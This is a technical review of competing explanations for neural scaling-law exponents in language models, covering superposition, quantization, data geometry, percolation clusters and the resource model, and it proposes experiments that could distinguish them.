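The two accounts differ in how many items fit into a model, so they give different width exponents for the same data. Under weak superposition, the model keeps about m features, one for each dimension, and the loss falls as 1/m^a. Under the quantization theory, the model learns N/c quanta, and since N grows roughly as m^2.5 in the Chinchilla family, the loss falls as 1/m^(2.5a).

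| Frequency by rank | a | Width exponent if m items fit | Width exponent if N/c items fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i^1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1/i^1.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 1/i^1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/i^1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.25 |

The width exponent of about 0.9 measured for language models is compatible with missing quanta if a is 0.36, or with missing features in the weak regime if a is 0.9. The measured slope of −1.24 is closer to the −1.36 that the first case requires than to the −1.9 of the second, but this is weak evidence because the method was biased on the parity data. Neither account gives a power law for Zipf frequencies, where a is 0, so if quanta explain the scaling, their frequencies must fall faster than those of words.

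### Could a model store quanta in superposition?

The quantization theory allows quanta to overlap in the hidden state, and the parameter count almost requires it. A model of Chinchilla's shape has a width of 8,192 and about 64 billion parameters outside its vocabulary. If each quantum took 10,000 parameters, the model could learn 6.4 million quanta, or almost 800 per dimension. If the result of each quantum has its own direction in the hidden state, these directions must overlap. To avoid overlap, each quantum would have to take nearly 8 million parameters.

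Superposition would not necessarily change how many quanta fit in a model. Under Adler and Shavit's lower bound, computing k features takes at least on the order of k ln k parameters, even in superposition. The number of quanta could then still grow almost in proportion to N, and the exponent for the loss from missing quanta would stay close to a.

The larger change concerns the quanta that the model has learned. The derivation assumes that their remaining loss does not depend on model size, but interference would add an error that shrinks with width. Combining the two theories in the simplest way gives

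L ≈ L₀ + A/N^a + B/m

with constants A and B. If N grows as m^2.5, the first term falls as 1/m^(2.5a) and the second as 1/m. Missing quanta dominate in large models if a is below 0.4, and interference dominates if a is above 0.4. With the Chinchilla value of about 0.35, the width exponents are 0.88 and 1, too close for a fit of the total loss to separate them.

Under superposition, a quantum could also be partly learned, because a model could store a skill but read it out poorly. The loss on individual tokens might then fall gradually. Quanta would also be harder to find from gradients, since different skills would share parameters.

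### Clusters that are both skills and surfaces

The quantization theory assumes power-law frequencies without explaining them. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive them from percolation theory, which describes how randomly connected points form clusters. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and links neighboring points if the same function gives the right output for both. Brill assumes that the links are random, and which clusters form depends on how common the links are. Above a critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and the problem becomes approximating a function on a single surface. At the critical density, there are clusters of many sizes, and each acts as a quantum with its own function.

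Each of these clusters is also a surface, with a dimension of 4 if the grid has at least six dimensions. A model does not learn such a quantum all at once. It gradually improves its approximation as it devotes more capacity to that cluster. Suppose that the loss on one cluster falls as 1/n_k^g, where n_k is the capacity the model gives it. The best division of capacity makes n_k proportional to p_k^(1/(1+g)), which leads to two regimes:

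- If g is larger than a, the model quickly learns each cluster well and moves on to rarer ones. The total loss falls as 1/N^a, as in the quantization theory.
- If g is smaller than a, the most common clusters keep a fixed share of the capacity however large the model grows. The total loss falls as 1/N^g, as in theories based on the geometry of the data.

For a ReLU network, the 4/d law gives g = 1. Brill also obtains a = 1, which puts such networks on the border between the regimes. The predicted data exponent is then 1/2, higher than the measured values.

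The prediction for model size depends on what N counts. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the exponent is 1, far above the Chinchilla value. If capacity is proportional to width, the loss falls as about 1/m, which Brill converts to an exponent of 0.387 in parameters. Missing skills could therefore produce an inverse width law without interference. On the border, however, a logarithm slows the decline, and if capacity equals width, Brill's formulas give a local width exponent of only about 0.71 at a width of 1,000 and 0.77 at 8,000.

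The derivation of a = 1 appears to contain a mistake. At the critical density, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), so the number of size s or larger falls as s^(−3/2). The kth largest cluster should therefore have size proportional to 1/k^(2/3). Brill instead uses the probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of size s or larger, which falls as s^(−1/2), and obtains 1/k². With 1/k^(2/3), the frequencies fall too slowly to produce a power law in the missing share.

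Brill's simulations don't settle this, because they grew each cluster from a starting point. That method picks large clusters more often and builds in the assumed 1/k². The measured losses did match the predictions that follow from a = 1. But the learner was a form of nearest-neighbor regression with g = 1/2, not a neural network, and it was told which cluster each point belonged to. The tests therefore support the account of how capacity is divided in one of the two regimes, but not the account of where the frequencies come from.

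### Sparse autoencoders and features that are surfaces

The same division of capacity could affect sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to count a language model's features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, replaced the model's capacity with the number of entries in the autoencoder's dictionary. If every feature is a single direction, one entry per feature is enough, and a larger dictionary finds rarer features. But some features may be curves or surfaces, such as a circle of directions. An autoencoder can then keep lowering its loss by covering a common one with more entries.

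In a simulation with a = 0.5, only the most common feature was a surface. When the loss on that feature fell slowly enough, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. If all features were surfaces with g = 0.05, the number found would grow as the 0.7th power of the dictionary size, so a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. Autoencoders trained on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions improved slowly, with g near 0.05, and could use at least 10,000 entries. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the improvement stopped after about two entries per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, since features in language models vary in strength. In one layer of the language model Gemma 2, few dictionary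 entries pointed in nearly the same direction, which is some evidence that the entries do not extensively cover surfaces.

Their estimate of *a* for real features is less convincing. In two autoencoders for Gemma, how often entries were active fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer that *a* is between 0.5 and 0.7. But by their definition the slope is −(1 + *a*), so *a* would be negative and the theory would give no power law. Entries may not correspond to single features, so these slopes may not describe the features. The same problem affects estimates of the critical width based on autoencoders, because several entries covering one surface would count as several features.

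## Where the theories disagree and what tests tell them apart

All three theories can produce a model-size exponent close to the 0.35 of the Chinchilla fits, so that exponent alone is not enough to tell them apart. They predict different results when the data or the shape of the network changes.

| | Superposition | Data geometry | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the loss | Interference between overlapping features | Cells too coarse for the target function | Quanta the model has not learned |
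| What sets the exponent | Geometry of the hidden space: 1 in width | Intrinsic dimension: 4/d in parameters | How steeply the use of quanta falls with rank: a in parameters |
| If frequencies in the data change | Same exponent, unless frequencies fall steeply | Same exponent, unless dimension or smoothness changes | New exponent |
| If width alone grows | The width term falls as 1/m until m nears n | The loss falls as 1/m^(8/d) | The loss falls as 1/m^(2a) |

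The kernel version of the geometric theory is an exception in the third row, because new frequencies can change the spectrum and therefore the exponent.

The last row is the most useful for a test. If a or 4/d is 0.35, widening a model at a fixed depth should make the loss fall as 1/m^0.7, compared with 1/m under superposition. The Chinchilla models cannot be used to measure this difference, because they get deeper as they get wider.

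### Exponents predicted from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive their data exponents from how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^β.

2. An estimate from D tokens of text has a sampling error of about 1/√D. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)).

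3. A longer context makes the next token more predictable. The remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as 1/n^γ.

4. Inserting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325 predict a data exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. Doubling the amount of text should extend the usable context by 48% and cut the reducible loss by 12%. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the measured values β = 0.94 and γ = 0.265 predict a data exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025.

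They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from each dataset, using models large enough that their size did not limit the loss. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their 95% intervals for all eight points on WikiText and for up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories. The two statistics also explained the separate loss curves for predictions from short and long contexts, which fell on a single curve after rescaling.

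The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Counting phrases cannot give γ for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their largest training runs. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ does describe the text. A larger limitation is that the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens.

These results leave the inverse width law untested, but they conflict with the broader claim that data changes only the coefficients of scaling laws.

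### Early and late training

Liu and Gore reply that both kinds of exponent exist, but at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predicted probabilities are fairly flat, the softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the one-third law applies. As evidence, they fitted the loss curves of four Pythia models with a free exponent and obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37.

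Two processes running side by side are not enough for this reconciliation. If one loss term fell as 1/D^0.14 and another as 1/D^(1/3), the slower, data-dependent term would dominate late in training, not early. For the order to be reversed, the data-dependent term has to stop falling or become negligible.

In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss curve can also steepen late in training. Once the usable context fills the model's context window, more data cannot extend it. The part of the loss due to limited context then becomes constant, and the rest falls faster. At the TinyStories rate, a thousand times as much text extends the usable context about 50-fold, from a few tens of tokens to near Pythia's window of 2,048. Late steepening would therefore fit either explanation.

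A decisive experiment would train large models on two kinds of text with clearly different predicted exponents, using several window lengths, until well after predictions had become peaked. If the exponents stayed different, the reply would be wrong. If both approached 1/3 and the point where they changed depended on the window length, that would favor the context-based account. If that point depended instead on how peaked the predictions were, that would favor the softmax explanation.

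The threshold for "peaked" has to be set in advance, or any data-dependent exponent could count as early. One candidate is the estimate by Liu, Liu and colleagues that the peaked regime begins when the scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6.

### Power laws from random walks

The reply also leaves out exponents for model size. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found that these exponents changed with the data when they trained small transformers on random walks through graphs (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*). Each token represents a node, and the next token is a randomly chosen neighbor, so the model only has to learn which nodes are connected.

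One of the graphs Barkeshli and colleagues used had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed links. Neither its node frequencies nor the transitions between nodes followed a power law, but the loss did. Exponential fits had about 7 times the squared error of power-law fits for loss against model size, and 24 times for loss against the amount of data. This is evidence against the view that a power law in the loss must come from one in the data, although they note that power laws could still develop in the network's activations.

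They then used text that was progressively closer to real language, starting with a bigram model of English, which chooses each token using only the one before it. After that they used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally ordinary web text. The table gives average exponents for two-layer transformers, with the spread across separate fits.

| Training data | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
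|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.02 |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Natural text | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

The model-size exponent for natural text is half that for the bigram model. Depth was the same, so the larger models differed only in width. The vocabulary was also the same, and the token frequencies were similar. If tokens are the features, superposition does not explain why the exponent changes.

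Another set of runs on natural text allows a rough estimate of the width exponent. These models also had two layers, with widths from 64 to 2,048. The parameter count includes the vocabulary, so it grew only 61-fold while the width grew 32-fold. The measured exponent of 0.354 in parameters therefore corresponds to about 0.42 in width. This is far below 1, and also below the 0.7 that the other theories would give if vocabulary parameters added no capacity. The 0.354 is almost exactly the Chinchilla value, as one would expect if vocabulary parameters do add capacity and the parameter count is the relevant measure of it.

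This may not be a refutation. The runs in the table used a different rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width, and some other different settings, and gave an exponent of 0.50 instead of 0.354 on the same kind of text. The training recipe can evidently shift an exponent as much as some changes of data do. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that nearly all their fits were sensitive to the range of sizes included.

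The fitted exponent may also be low because the narrowest models lie below the critical width that Guo and colleagues describe. If so, leaving the narrowest models out of the fit should raise the exponent towards 1. If it stays near 0.4, the inverse width law has a serious problem, at least for shallow networks.

### Other routes to an exponent near 1

Besides superposition and the variance-limited argument, there is at least one other explanation of a width exponent of 1. Song, Liu and colleagues obtained the same exponent from networks in which features did not share neurons (*A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, 2024). Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore worked on this model before they proposed the superposition account.

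The resource model treats neurons as a supply that different subtasks compete for. It assumes that the loss on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons serving it, and that the losses of subtasks add up. For two subtasks with k₁ and k₂ neurons, the total is

L = A/k₁ + B/k₂

For a fixed total number of neurons, the total loss is lowest when k₁/k₂ = √(A/B). The best ratio does not depend on network size, so doubling the network doubles the number of neurons for each subtask and halves the total loss.

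In their basic experiment, Song and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute x², with a penalty on the weights that switched off unneeded neurons. As they made the task more important relative to the penalty, the network used more neurons, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number in use. When the network had to square two inputs separately, the ratio between the numbers of neurons used for each input stayed nearly constant.

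However, the network's width was 1,000 throughout. The number of active neurons changed only because the relative strength of the penalty changed, and a weaker penalty can lower the loss by itself. These experiments therefore do not show what happens when a network gets wider.

The cause of the exponent is also unclear. Liu and colleagues describe many of the model's parameters as doing the same job with independent noise, so that their errors average out. Song and colleagues looked for this in the x² experiment but found that the errors of different neuron pairs were almost perfectly correlated or anticorrelated, so averaging independent errors cannot explain their result.

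Three explanations of a 1/m law apply under different conditions. The resource model describes networks with spare neurons, where each neuron serves one subtask. The variance-limited argument describes wide networks trained on a small, fixed dataset, whose predictions still depend on their random initial weights. The superposition explanation requires more features than dimensions and applies even with unlimited data. Large language models seem closest to the superposition case, though parts of a network could have spare neurons for common tasks.

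Adding data should end the variance-limited law but not the other two. Reducing the number of features below the network's width should remove interference but not the decline in loss that the resource model predicts. Averaging the outputs of several networks would be less informative because it would partly cancel interference errors as well as variance errors, since networks that arrange their feature vectors differently make different interference errors.

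Another test is whether adding layers lowers the loss. To convert their scaling law from neurons to parameters, Song and colleagues assume that depth grows in proportion to width but that extra layers no longer help. This gives a parameter exponent of 1/3, close to Chinchilla's, though they say the match could be a coincidence. If extra layers no longer help, developers should widen their models at a fixed depth, and the loss would then fall as 1/N^(1/2). In Liu and Gore's combined formula, widening alone eventually leaves only the depth term to reduce. Their Chinchilla fit favors including that term, with a coefficient 14 times its standard error.

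### Would more superposition make better models?

Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging strong superposition could improve language models, because it lowers the loss in the toy model. Encouraging superposition here means representing more features, since more overlap among the same features would only raise the loss.

Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, a transformer design that keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at unit length, and to optimizers that train stably without weight decay. Both have performed well, and both resemble changes that increased superposition in the toy model. Liu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible reason for the good results, but they did not measure whether these models represent more features. Normalizing weights or dropping weight decay also changes the size of each training step relative to the weights, which could improve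 training by itself.

The suggestion is also in tension with premise 2. If ordinary language models already represent nearly all their features, encouraging superposition can add little. A large gain from representing more features would imply that ordinary models had been dropping many of them.

Any gain could come from a lower coefficient or a higher exponent, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may come only from the coefficient. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the width term is about 0.047 at a width of 8,192. Lowering the coefficient by 10% would reduce the loss at that width by about 0.005, and at every size it would have the same effect as making the model 11% wider. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 would instead reduce the term by a further 21% with every tenfold increase in width. The total loss at Chinchilla's width would still differ by only about 0.01, so detecting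 the change would take careful training at several widths.

Liu and Gore later argued that most such improvements change coefficients. They cite Muon, a newer optimizer that appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. Liu and colleagues do not expect a larger width exponent for natural language, but they think one may be possible in specialized domains where a few features dominate.

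In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues varied width separately from parameter count. They split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy on logical tasks improved, especially where many features had shared each neuron. A theory that measures capacity only by parameter count would not predict this gain, but reduced interference could explain it. Random splits worked almost as well as chosen ones, so the gain did not depend much on separating particular features. However, the experiment widened layers of neurons in small networks, not the hidden state of a language model.

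### Where the width law should end

The inverse width law cannot continue forever if the number of features is finite. The Welch bound, about 1/m − 1/n, reaches zero once a model has as many dimensions as features, and the decline should steepen well before that point. If the loss follows this bound, its local exponent is

1/(1 − m/n)

which reaches 2 when the width is half the number of features. Liu and colleagues say that if tokens are the features, the width-limited loss should depart from a power law and vanish as the width reaches the vocabulary size. They add that the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. The choice makes a large difference.

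| Width m | Local exponent with 50,000 features | Local exponent with 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.09 | 1.004 |
| 8,192 | 1.20 | 1.008 |
| 16,384 | 1.49 | 1.017 |

At the width-to-depth ratio of 64 from the Chinchilla fit, a model 50,000 dimensions wide would have about 23 trillion parameters, some 330 times as many as Chinchilla. A model a million dimensions wide would have about 190 quadrillion, nearly three million times as many as Chinchilla.

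If tokens set the limit, existing models should already show some steepening. The average exponent would be 1.08 between widths of 768 and 9,216, roughly the range of the OPT family. The measured exponent is 0.91, so there is no sign of steepening, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty from fitting the constants.

Concepts are harder to count. Guo and colleagues mention that researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from language models, but such counts depend on the method. A very long list of concepts would also be a problem for the law, which holds only above the critical width. If language contains an almost endless supply of rare facts, perhaps no practical model is wide enough to reach that point.

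Testing models with a different vocabulary would take less compute than building enormous models. A model that reads text one byte at a time has only 256 tokens, so above a width of 256 its token vectors need not overlap. In Sun and colleagues' byte-level experiments, the best 50-million-parameter model was already about 320 dimensions wide. If the losses of wider byte-level models still fall as 1/m at a fixed depth, the features responsible cannot be the tokens.
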